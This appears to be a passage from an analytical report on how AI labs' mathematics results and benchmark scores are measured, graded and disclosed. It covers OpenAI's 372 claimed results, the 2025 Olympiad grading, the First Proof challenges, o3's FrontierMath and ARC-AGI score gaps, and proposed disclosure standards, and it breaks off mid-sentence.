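OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for mathematics at this level. Seventeen faults in 722 manuscripts is a rate of about 2%, but those are only the faults found in four days, in a collection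 that includes a 199-page paper, so the final number will probably be higher.

The withdrawals also show that the results depend on one another. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. That proof relies on two other new results in the release, and four papers cite a new theorem about the Riemann zeta function. One error could therefore invalidate several results, so the 372 results are weaker evidence about the model than 372 unrelated ones would be.

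The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and the model proved that none has real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", as TechSpot reported. OpenAI says that this result and a case of the Hodge conjecture did not follow its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the zeta function result needed far more than three hours. A person also edited the write-up for readability. So the description of one prompt and three hours may not apply to the most celebrated theorem in the release.

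An average can easily hide such a case. If 371 of the results had taken two hours each and the zeta function theorem 374 hours, the average would still be three hours. A median would be much more informative, and a list with one figure per result would be better still.

OpenAI probably published the prompts for ten of the results. Leech and colleagues report that it did and link to the repository itself. OpenAI's announcement lists summaries of the model's reasoning for the same ten results, along with estimates of compute and statistics on the number of problems attempted. It doesn't mention prompts, and press reports mention only the summaries, but neither contradicts Leech and colleagues. The other 362 results have neither a prompt nor a summary, so readers can't see whether the "single prompt" was one line or several pages of hints from an expert.

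### What the 9.3% covers

The 372 successes among about 4,000 open problems give a success rate of 9.3%, which Leech and colleagues call "insanely impressive". Luck has little effect on a rate based on so many problems. If the problems were independent, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. The definition of success matters more, since counting only the full solutions (about 234) lowers the rate to 5.9%.

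Counting the failures also raises the cost of each result. If every problem took the same three hours, the model used 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results and 51 for each full solution. The estimate by Leech and colleagues would rise from $100–$1,000 per result to about $1,100–$11,000, which is still cheap by the standards of September. On the same assumptions, the whole evaluation took between 4 and 80 billion tokens, less than the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents produced on Navier–Stokes alone.

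OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether these assumptions are right, and the most important missing detail is the number of attempts. If OpenAI ran each prompt ten times and counted a problem as solved when any attempt succeeded, a success rate of 9.3% per problem would correspond to only about 1% per attempt, assuming equally hard problems. If the three hours also covered only the successful attempt, each result would have taken about 320 hours, including failed attempts.

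The attempts may also have had unequal budgets. A model that stopped early on hopeless problems would have used less time on its failures than one that kept going until it hit a limit. Including failures, the total time per result would be about 13 hours if the failures took one hour on average, and about 100 hours if they took ten.

The rate also depends on who chose the 4,000 problems and how. It would be higher if mathematicians at OpenAI picked problems that looked within reach than if software copied every open question from old papers. A professor can use the 9.3% as a forecast for her own open problem only if it resembles those on OpenAI's list.

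The rate also depends on which results OpenAI considered worth publishing. According to the Scientific American report that Slashdot summarized, the 372 results either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them, and "substantial" is a matter of judgment. A generous standard would inflate the rate, while a strict one would lower it by excluding correct but minor results.

There is weak evidence that OpenAI had a strict standard for which successes to keep. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. If OpenAI gave its model all 500, the model got results on 18% of them but on only 8% of the other 3,500. It would be a little odd for a model to do better on the more important problems, unless OpenAI had dropped many successes on the less important ones. But famous problems also have more published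 work for a model to build on, which might explain the difference.

The number of failed attempts can also affect how many of the announced proofs are correct. Suppose the model wrote a wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result, and OpenAI's checking let 1% of them through. About 36 of the 372 results would be wrong. If the model wrote ten wrong proofs per problem, the same checking would let through about 360. A company that makes more attempts therefore needs stricter checking. Lean is strict enough, but more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof at first. Constantin reported that one mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that all of them had been properly checked.

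### The earlier figure of 45%

Leech and colleagues point out that 9.3% is much lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, a figure they take from a post on X by Elliot Glazer. A success rate depends on the model, the set of problems and the procedure, so the difference alone doesn't show that one of the numbers is false or that the model got worse.

The whole gap between the two rates could come from measuring them on different problems. Suppose the 4,000 problems included 800 that were fairly easy for the model, and it solved 45% of those, or 360. It would need only 12 more successes among the other 3,200 to reach 372. The model would then have solved 45% of the easier problems and 9.3% of the full set, without any change in the model. On September 21, OpenAI reported that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. If the 45% refers to that work, the model had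 tried more than 220 problems, few enough that OpenAI's staff could have chosen each one by hand.

Extra attempts could have the same effect. If each problem had a 9.3% chance of being solved per attempt, six attempts at each would solve about 44% of them. OpenAI may also have allowed more computation per problem or counted partial progress more generously. To choose among these explanations, readers would need the list of problems behind the 45% and the number of attempts at each.

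Until then, the 9.3% is the more useful figure, because readers at least know roughly which two numbers OpenAI divided, and they can inspect everything in the numerator. The 3,600 or so failures are harder to inspect. A list of them would let mathematicians see which fields the model struggles in, and anyone could give the same problems to the next model.

### Which compute figures matter

"Three hours of ChatGPT Pro" is an awkward unit because the conversion to tokens by Leech and colleagues spans a factor of 20, and OpenAI can change how fast its product runs. A count of tokens per attempt would be better, because readers could see how much work a single run took and judge roughly whether an ordinary customer could afford one. A token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one, so the company should also give a price or an amount of computation per token.

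Readers need the *number of attempts and agents* to turn a success into a success rate. A hundred agents that exchange messages differ from a hundred separate attempts because the agents can build on each other's partial results, so the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply to them.

*Total spending, including failures*, is what the company paid to get its successes, and it can't easily make this figure look better by choosing which runs to mention. *Human hours* matter because a few hours from an expert may save an enormous amount of computation. People spend time choosing the problems, redirecting the agents, reading the drafts and sorting the results, and an outsider with access to the model but without OpenAI's mathematicians would have to supply that time. *Compute used for grading and selection* matters too, because when one model writes a hundred proofs and another reads them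 all, the reading can take as much compute as the writing.

OpenAI's three big mathematical announcements of 2026 covered different parts of this list. A dash marks a figure that OpenAI did not announce.

| Figure | Ten results, August | Navier–Stokes, September | 372 results, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per success | About $200 in tokens ($2,000 for all ten) | About 130 billion tokens | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average |
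| Agents | — | About 10,000 | One for most results |
| Problems tried | — | All open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others | About 4,000 |
| Attempts per problem | — | — | — |
| Total, including failures | — | About 300 billion tokens | — |
| Human hours | — | — | — |
| Grading and selection | — | 17 hours for the Lean version | — |

OpenAI disclosed the most about computation in September, but for the result that used the most computation and was the least typical. In October it disclosed the most about the number of problems, but it gave the computation only for the successes. It gave no human hours for any of the three announcements, even though people helped prepare the August manuscripts and steered the agents in September.

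These gaps make "cost per solved problem" ambiguous. A company might run a model ten times on each of 100 problems, at $20 a run, and solve five of them. For each solved problem, the successful run would cost $20 and all ten runs would cost $200. The runs on all 100 problems would cost $20,000, or $4,000 per solved problem. Another $10,000 for staff and grading would raise that to $6,000. The company could honestly report any of these figures as its cost per solved problem, and the largest is 300 times the smallest.

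In real cases, the cost per success also depends on which attempts are counted. OpenAI's August figure of about $2,000 was the total for all ten results, so each solution cost about $200 in tokens. Willison misread it as the price of each result. If the rumor that OpenAI tried 500 problems is right, and the failures also cost about $200 each, OpenAI spent about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. For Navier–Stokes, the estimate at the prices Willison used rises from about $6.5 million to $15 million when it includes the tokens used on the other problems.

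The right figure depends on what the reader wants to know. A laboratory that only wants to repeat a known success can budget for the successful run, plus a few more in case of bad luck. A mathematician with an unsolved problem doesn't know whether the model can solve it, so she should look at total spending divided by the number of successes. A government estimating what criminals would spend to find one serious flaw in widely used software should do the same, because the criminals would pay for their failures too.

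## Who should set and grade the tests, and have company scores held up?

Even if readers know how many problems a model tried, and at what cost, they still have to trust whoever counted the successes. For the 372 results of October 2026, OpenAI chose the problems, ran the model and decided what counted as substantial progress. Lean did part of the checking, but Leech and colleagues wrote four days later that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Schools don't let students, even honest ones, set and mark their own exams, because small generous decisions add up.

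A *grading protocol* is the set of rules for who judges the answers, what criteria they use, and what they know. It also has to cover where the problems come from and who has seen them. A company that writes its own problems may pick kinds that its model is good at. A company that sees someone else's problems in advance may tune its model to them, perhaps without meaning to. Problems that people have discussed online or typed into a chatbot may also be in the training data.

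Graders paid by the company have a reason to be generous. Unpaid graders can also be biased if they know an answer came from a famous model and are excited about AI or hate it. Hiding the source of each answer reduces both problems.

Graders need criteria for partial credit before they see any answers, and a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose two graders each miss a fatal error in 10% of flawed proofs, and their mistakes are independent. Then 1% of flawed proofs get through if both graders must accept a proof, compared with 19% if one acceptance is enough.

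A company can also have a model grade the answers, which is cheap enough to do for thousands of them. But the grader may miss the same kinds of errors that the answering model makes, especially if one company trained both. The company should therefore report how often the grader agrees with human experts on a sample of the answers.

### The Olympiad gold medals of 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each tested an unreleased model on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, but they used different graders. The IMO is a yearly competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Each company announced that its model had solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42. That was the minimum for a gold medal, so either model would have missed gold if it had lost one more point.

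OpenAI recruited three former IMO medalists to grade its model's proofs and posted the proofs online, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). OpenAI said the three worked independently and had to agree on every score. Google DeepMind instead had the IMO's coordinators, who mark the students' scripts, grade its model's answers by the same criteria, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

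Coordinators at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) normally have a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, and the leaders of each national team also read their own students' scripts (Chen, *IMO 2024 and 2025*, 2025). Some people at the competition doubted that the AI companies' answers got the same treatment. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. *IMO 2025* (2025) called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from going through the official channels.

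Neither complaint named Google, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google's score of 35 points. The score is therefore unlikely to have come from an informal conversation at a party. However, Google didn't say in its announcement how many coordinators read the proofs or how they settled disagreements.

OpenAI's graders were less independent than Google's, but they seem to have got the score right. Anyone could read the proofs, and the research group Epoch AI found no logical gap in either company's five solutions (*We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, 2025).

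None of the graders could check how the models had produced the proofs. Google's announcement ends with a note that the IMO's review did not validate the company's "system, processes, or underlying model". According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar said of all the companies that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of compute.

Both companies said they had kept to the contestants' time limit, but a time limit means little for software, because a thousand copies of a model can do 4,500 hours of work in a 4.5-hour session. Google said its system explored many possible solutions in parallel. It also disclosed that it had given the model general hints on IMO problems and access to a collection of high-quality solutions. OpenAI said, in a message that a user copied to the Lean Zulip, that its model had used no tools and looked nothing up during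 the exam, though the company had trained it on carefully selected mathematics. So the two companies may have earned the same score under quite different conditions.

The companies also quarreled over timing. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, July 19, and Google followed on Monday. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said Google had waited because the IMO's board had asked all AI companies to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had been properly recognized. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied to critics that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which it did. Companies that cooperated with the IMO had reportedly agreed to wait until July 28, though Google later got permission to publish sooner. OpenAI was not in that group, so it may not have known about the agreement.

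This dispute was mainly about manners, but it came from a gap in the protocol. The IMO had no formal rules for AI entrants, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, so a company could keep quiet about a bad result, whereas the IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero. Readers therefore don't know how many companies tried the exam and didn't report their results.

This exam would not have been very informative even with perfect grading. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, had solved the problem rated 25 when testers gave it four tries. The gold medals were good evidence that the new models were more reliable, since each submitted one answer per problem and got these five right. But any model whose limit was between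 25 and 50 would have received the same score.

### First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics challenge held in February 2026, was meant to limit who had seen the questions beforehand. Its eleven organizers took the questions from their own research and had not presented the answers, each about five pages or less, even in talks. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later. None of the organizers worked for or consulted with an AI company during the project, and they took no outside funding for it.

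Even so, two of the ten questions were contaminated. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed, and an archived copy of one organizer's website contained a sketch of the proof for problem 1, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The organizers had also tried many of the questions beforehand on public models from Google and OpenAI. They turned off data sharing for training, but the companies still kept the chats for a few days or weeks. There is no sign that anyone at either company looked at them.

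The February round had no official graders. OpenAI judged its internal model's answers itself, with help from outside experts. Six days after posting the answers, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had changed its mind about its proof for problem 2. Its graders, who had only days to judge research mathematics, had therefore been wrong about at least one of the six proofs they were most confident in.

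Some of the five remaining proofs are also stronger evidence about the model than others. OpenAI was still training the model during the challenge. According to James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, an early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later versions solved at least three more over the following days. Problems 9 and 10 were also the only ones that public models had solved in the organizers' tests, and problem 9 was one of the contaminated pair. The evidence that OpenAI had a model much better than its public ones is therefore limited to problems 4, 5 and 6.

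*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a round held between March and June in which the organizers ran every test themselves on rented servers. In February they had only asked entrants to share transcripts if possible, and some solutions had been nearly impossible to vet. In the new round, each system got one try at ten new problems and had 24 hours to finish, with no human input. It had to log its tokens, including reasoning tokens, and the organizers could publish its code, logs and answers. They set no token limit but reported the cost of every run.

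About 30 mathematicians graded the answers at Harvard over two days, with two or three referees for each answer. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so referees didn't know which system they were reading. OpenAI and Anthropic had donated money, some of which went to the referees as modest research funding. This funding would be more worrying if the referees had known whose answers they were grading.

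Referees rated each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. They called an error minor if they were sure a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. The organizers then read all the reports and gave each answer one verdict, counting it as a success if it needed at most minor revisions. On seven problems, at least one of the four systems succeeded. On two others, the best answer needed major revisions, so accepting such answers would have raised the combined score from seven to nine.

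The referees' reports include much that a bare score leaves out. Three systems passed on problem 2, which the mathematician Richard Schwartz had adapted from his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands. All three followed his earlier proof without properly crediting him, and one followed it line by line in places and used his labels for the edges. One referee complained that a solution cited other papers but not "mine", which suggests that Schwartz graded answers to his own problem. He was well placed to spot the borrowing, but a problem's author could also be too hard on an unfamiliar method.

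The scores also depend on the choice of problems. Before the test, the organizers tried the candidate problems on several public models and discarded two whose answers followed quickly from published work. Those models solved none of the final ten. This makes the ten a good test of new ability, but the same systems should do better on an ordinary selection of small research problems.

*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, OpenAI's best public system at the time, solved four or five of the ten problems. The range reflects answers that fell near the line between minor and major revisions. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that academics had built mainly around the same model, solved six or seven. OpenAI's system cost $117 for all ten problems, and ProofCouncil cost $3,186 for the nine it answered. Using the higher scores and including the cost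 of failed attempts, that is about $23 and $455 per solved problem.

Nature called First Proof's second batch the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. But it excluded unreleased models. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organizers turned down offers to test companies' internal systems because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use. That summer, the organizers also held a separate community experiment open to any AI system. They asked entrants for complete transcripts and a record of tokens or costs, but verified neither.

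According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the organizers of the October round scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They also gave bad answers negative scores, so that a system would score better by submitting nothing than by submitting a bad answer. Without that penalty, a system loses nothing by submitting a guess, and the referees have to spend hours on it.

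First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, solved seven of the ten new problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, now built on Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model with published weights, made major errors in every answer it submitted. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so a single score combining correctness and scholarship would have misrepresented its performance.

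### OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini

Since First Proof does not test unreleased models, outsiders usually have to wait for a release to see whether the company's earlier scores hold up. The best-known case is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. It is old by the standards of the field, but independent testers examined it unusually closely.

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of several hundred mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. Most rival models scored about 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. A program can grade FrontierMath without human judgment, because each answer is a number or a formula. OpenAI ran the test itself. Epoch AI, which had created FrontierMath, tested the released o3 in April and got about 10%.

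By then FrontierMath had become controversial for another reason. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's problems, as Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that brought this to wide attention, argued that most people had believed the problems would stay private and only Epoch AI would run the test.

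Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it without testing the model on the 50 reserved problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The low score in April is some evidence that OpenAI did not train o3 on the solutions, because the released model would probably have memorized many of them and scored higher when Epoch AI tested it. But a company can also use a set of problems to choose among versions of a model, which would inflate the score without any memorization.

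The official answers weren't fully reliable either. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. A model that solved a problem correctly would have lost the point if the official answer was wrong, so scores on the old version are only rough measures of ability.

o3 also set a record on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Here an outside organization, ARC Prize, tested the unreleased model on puzzles that it had not published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives a score of 75.7% within a compute limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The cheaper run used six samples per puzzle and the expensive one 1,024. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, which the rules allowed, but a reader could not assume that it would do as well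 on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

The o3 released to customers in April 2025 scored only 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, The Decoder reported. OpenAI told ARC Prize that this was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. The released model could process images, which the December preview could not, and it ran with less computation. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimized it for speed and real-world use, according to Dataconomy.

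o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in early 2025, had a similar gap on FrontierMath. OpenAI reported that it solved more than 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use the programming language Python. Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

| Model and test | Higher score | Lower score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
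| o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% (ARC Prize, preview) | 41% and 53% (ARC Prize, released version) | Model and budget |
| o3 on FrontierMath | More than 25% (OpenAI, preview) | About 10% (Epoch AI, released version) | Model and tester; probably also budget, scaffold and problem set |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath | More than 32% (OpenAI) | 11% (Epoch AI) | Tester; possibly budget, scaffold and problem set |

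### Why the scores fell

An independent tester can get a lower score than the company reported even if the company didn't exaggerate. For example, the company may have changed the model before releasing it, or the tester may have used a weaker scaffold, a smaller budget or different problems.

The ARC-AGI-1 scores leave the fewest possible explanations for the drop, because ARC Prize ran the test both times. The preview did solve those puzzles, so OpenAI's claim about it was true, but the model customers could buy scored lower. Its smaller compute budget must explain some of the drop, though perhaps not all of it. The preview gained only 12 points from 172 times as much computation, while the released model scored about 35 points lower than the preview even when both ran on their lower-compute settings. But those two settings may have had very different compute budgets, so nobody outside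 OpenAI can say how much of the 35-point gap came from changes to the model.

A change of model is a less likely explanation for o3-mini, because OpenAI reported its score for the model it was releasing. Epoch AI, which used the full set of problems, suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computation, or tested the model on only some of the problems.

The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose OpenAI tested o3-mini on some fraction f of Epoch AI's problems and solved 32% of them. It then solved 0.32 × f of the full set, and if the model performed equally well in both tests, this can't exceed the 11% that Epoch AI found:

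0.32 × f ≤ 0.11, so f ≤ 0.34

OpenAI would therefore have had to test at most about a third of the problems, including nearly all the ones o3-mini could solve. But OpenAI also reported that the model solved more than 28% of the hardest tier, which would be strange for a set of easy problems. Most of the gap probably came from the scaffold or the budget. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing its prompts, token limits and list of problems.

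For o3 on FrontierMath, all four explanations remain possible. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's tests of o3 or o3-mini. Someone at Epoch AI also pointed out in an online discussion that OpenAI's announcements of the two models each gave two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, and that Epoch AI did not know what the higher scores meant. If OpenAI's lower score for o3 came from an ordinary run, the released model did about as well as the preview did under ordinary conditions. The headlines used the higher score, and readers could not tell how much extra effort had gone into it.

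### Comparisons from 2026

More recent claims have held up somewhat better, though the tests were not the same before and after. In February 2026, OpenAI thought its internal model had solved at least five of First Proof's ten problems, with some human help and with OpenAI choosing among several attempts. By June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved four or five of ten new problems with one attempt at each and no help. The new problems had proofs of up to eight pages instead of five, and independent referees graded the answers. OpenAI's claim that its models could solve about half of such problems was therefore roughly true of a product that anyone could buy four months later. This doesn't show that the February model could have done the same without help, since OpenAI had those four months to improve its models.

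Astra is a weaker case of confirmation. OpenAI credited its ten August theorems to an internal version of Astra, and in October the released version solved seven of First Proof's ten problems from a fixed prompt, at $3.60 per problem tried. The October result was good reason to stop doubting that Astra could prove research-level theorems on its own. But humans had already solved every First Proof problem in at most 12 pages, whereas the August problems had been open for years, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra would do on open problems.

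The Olympiad models are even harder to compare with anything on sale. OpenAI's researchers said that the techniques behind their gold medal were not in GPT-5, which the company released a few weeks later. Google offered subscribers Deep Think, but Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, described it as a "lightweight version" of the system. So even if a subscriber had given Deep Think the Olympiad problems and it had failed, Google's claim could still have been true.

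### What so few cases can show

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often companies' scores are wrong. In all three comparisons in the table, the independent score for the public version was lower than the company's score. But even if only 37% of such scores fell on retesting, three statistically independent comparisons would all show a fall about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These three are far from statistically independent, since they come from one company, two related models and about five months. Journalists are also more likely to write about a score that collapses than one that holds up, and nobody outside a company can retest a model it never releases.

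There is still good reason to expect scores to fall between announcement and release. A company can use a great deal of computation on one impressive demonstration, but it has to serve a released model to millions of people at a price they will pay. In the o3 cases, the lower scores in the table are about 40% to 65% below the higher ones, so somebody deciding whether to buy a model should not plan around its pre-release score.

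Someone who wants to know what the company can do should make the opposite adjustment. In December 2024, OpenAI had a system that could solve 87.5% of ARC Prize's puzzles, and releasing a cheaper one the following April did not end its access to that system. A regulator who had tested only the released o3 would have underestimated what OpenAI's staff could run.

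## What do proposed disclosure standards ask for, and do companies comply?

OpenAI must know how it picked its 4,000 problems and how many times it ran the model on each, so it could fill most of the gaps in its October 2026 announcement without new research. In 2026, mathematicians and AI researchers wrote several standards for what a company should disclose. One came out a week before the October release and was written with that release in mind, so readers can check whether OpenAI complied.

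### The mathematicians' list

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies were damaging the subject by using its famous open problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) posted the declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by September 22. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board of its own. They declined and organized independently, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026).

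The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has nine members. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that they take no money, nobody else joins their discussions, and they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public except "the obvious confidentiality requirements". At least two members were already involved in the dispute. OpenAI had asked Timothy Gowers to check a proof in May, and Hairer had signed the Fields medalists' declaration. The group still seems about as independent as it can be when a company's request led to its creation.

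AGMAI asked mathematicians how an AI lab should release its results and received more than 600 replies. It published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) on September 29 and said that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported the recommendations. This is only a rough guide to what mathematicians want, because a plurality can be well short of a majority and people who answer such a survey probably have stronger opinions than those who don't.

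AGMAI recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a proof publish it in the usual way, by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Its special rules are for proofs that nobody understands yet. For each of these, the lab should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summarized chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works), the time taken and the estimated cost of the computation, and explain how it came to use AI on that problem. A lab that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

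AGMAI also recommended that labs search the literature, cite earlier work even if the model found the same ideas independently, and formalize proofs as far as possible. Labs should deposit the papers in repositories that no lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of every change, which would stop a company from quietly replacing a faulty proof. It also said labs should help pay for the work of understanding the proofs, but existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money.

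AGMAI's recommendations do not bind OpenAI. The group states on its website that it has no decision-making power at any company and that each company remains responsible for its own decisions. As Hairer put it, the labs can ignore the group. In October, OpenAI wrote only that it had "drawn on" AGMAI's advice and public recommendations.

### OpenAI's October release

The table compares AGMAI's main requests with OpenAI's announcement of October 6 and the counts that Leech and colleagues made four days later.

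| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI provided | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | "An internal frontier model", the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof | Partly met |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for ten of 372 | Partly met |
| Summarized chain of thought for each result | Summaries for the same ten | Partly met |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | One average, in hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly met |
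| How the lab chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement | Not met |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 3,600 of 4,000 | Met |
| A repository that no lab controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub | Not met |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% | Partly met |
| Support for human understanding | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs | Partly met |

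OpenAI fully met one of the nine requests by giving the total number of problems attempted, which is important because readers need it to calculate a success rate. Even "fully met" is slightly generous, since OpenAI didn't show that the failed problems were comparable to the solved ones. "Partly met" is also generous for disclosing ten prompts, which cover less than 3% of the results.

OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, too little time to search the literature carefully for 372 results, and AGMAI had asked labs to publish significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases and said it was exploring community-hosted repositories. But the lack of time doesn't explain the missing prompts. If nearly every result took only one prompt, OpenAI could have published the other 362 by copying them into a file.

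A company could meet every request on AGMAI's list and still leave readers unable to interpret its success rate. AGMAI didn't explicitly ask for the number of attempts per problem, the hours people spent, or how the company selected and graded the answers. A company could also technically comply by reporting the time and cost of only its successful runs. AGMAI can't check what a lab discloses, so a false statement about prompts would count as compliance until someone leaked the truth.

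### Other standards from 2026

AGMAI's recommendations are for AI labs, whereas the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, June 2026) mostly concerns what mathematicians should do. Its working group of 16 asks mathematicians to include a section in each paper on the tools and computing resources they used. The group also wants humans to keep full responsibility for correctness and citations. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the 16, told Gizmodo that disclosing tools might be the easiest recommendation to put into practice (*A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*).

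The working group asks mathematical societies and research funders to insist on peer-reviewed publication, and policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. It also wants collaborations between mathematicians and companies to meet the standards that mathematicians expect of one another. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. But a company that publishes on its own website can ignore the declaration as easily as it can ignore AGMAI's list.

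Alper and colleagues' principle is that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument, and they make no exception for material too sensitive to publish. That works for proofs, because nobody else can accept a proof with a secret step, but not for a test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, whose questions the public should not see.

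Most claims about AI models are test scores, which companies report even less completely than proofs. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects published scores and shows what is missing from each report. They reviewed 52 papers to decide what a good report contains, then applied the system to about 100,000 results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length.

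When a developer and an independent tester had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the testers' contained 16.6% of them. Some settings may have been in documents that the system didn't read, so the developers' figure could be too low. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases, and without the settings a reader can't tell why. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second score to compare.

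The Evaluation Cards system fills in much of each card automatically, because earlier schemes that relied on people to complete long forms had little success. Developers don't have to fill in every field, so they can leave out sensitive material, but readers can't tell whether a field was left blank for a good reason, for a bad one or by mistake. The cards would make omissions easier to see, but developers would have little reason to correct them unless customers or regulators started asking about the blanks.

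Chaudhury's audit, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that only 21% of 61 claims by developers were directly verifiable. It scored each claim on six fields relevant to whether someone could reproduce it. Even if the claims had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

Some of the common faults the audit found would be easier to fix than others. A company could clarify ambiguous wording without revealing anything confidential, and it could publish most of the missing details of its test protocols without harm. Letting outsiders see the context of an evaluation would require the company to give up some control.

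*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) has the most developed answer to the problem of sensitive material. The proposal covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, that claim a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or ready for release. Researchers submitting these papers would have to list each such claim, state exactly which version of the model they tested and in what conditions, and identify the evidence a reader would need. The list is meant to fit with STREAM, an existing standard for reporting tests.

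Each claim would then go into one of three tiers:

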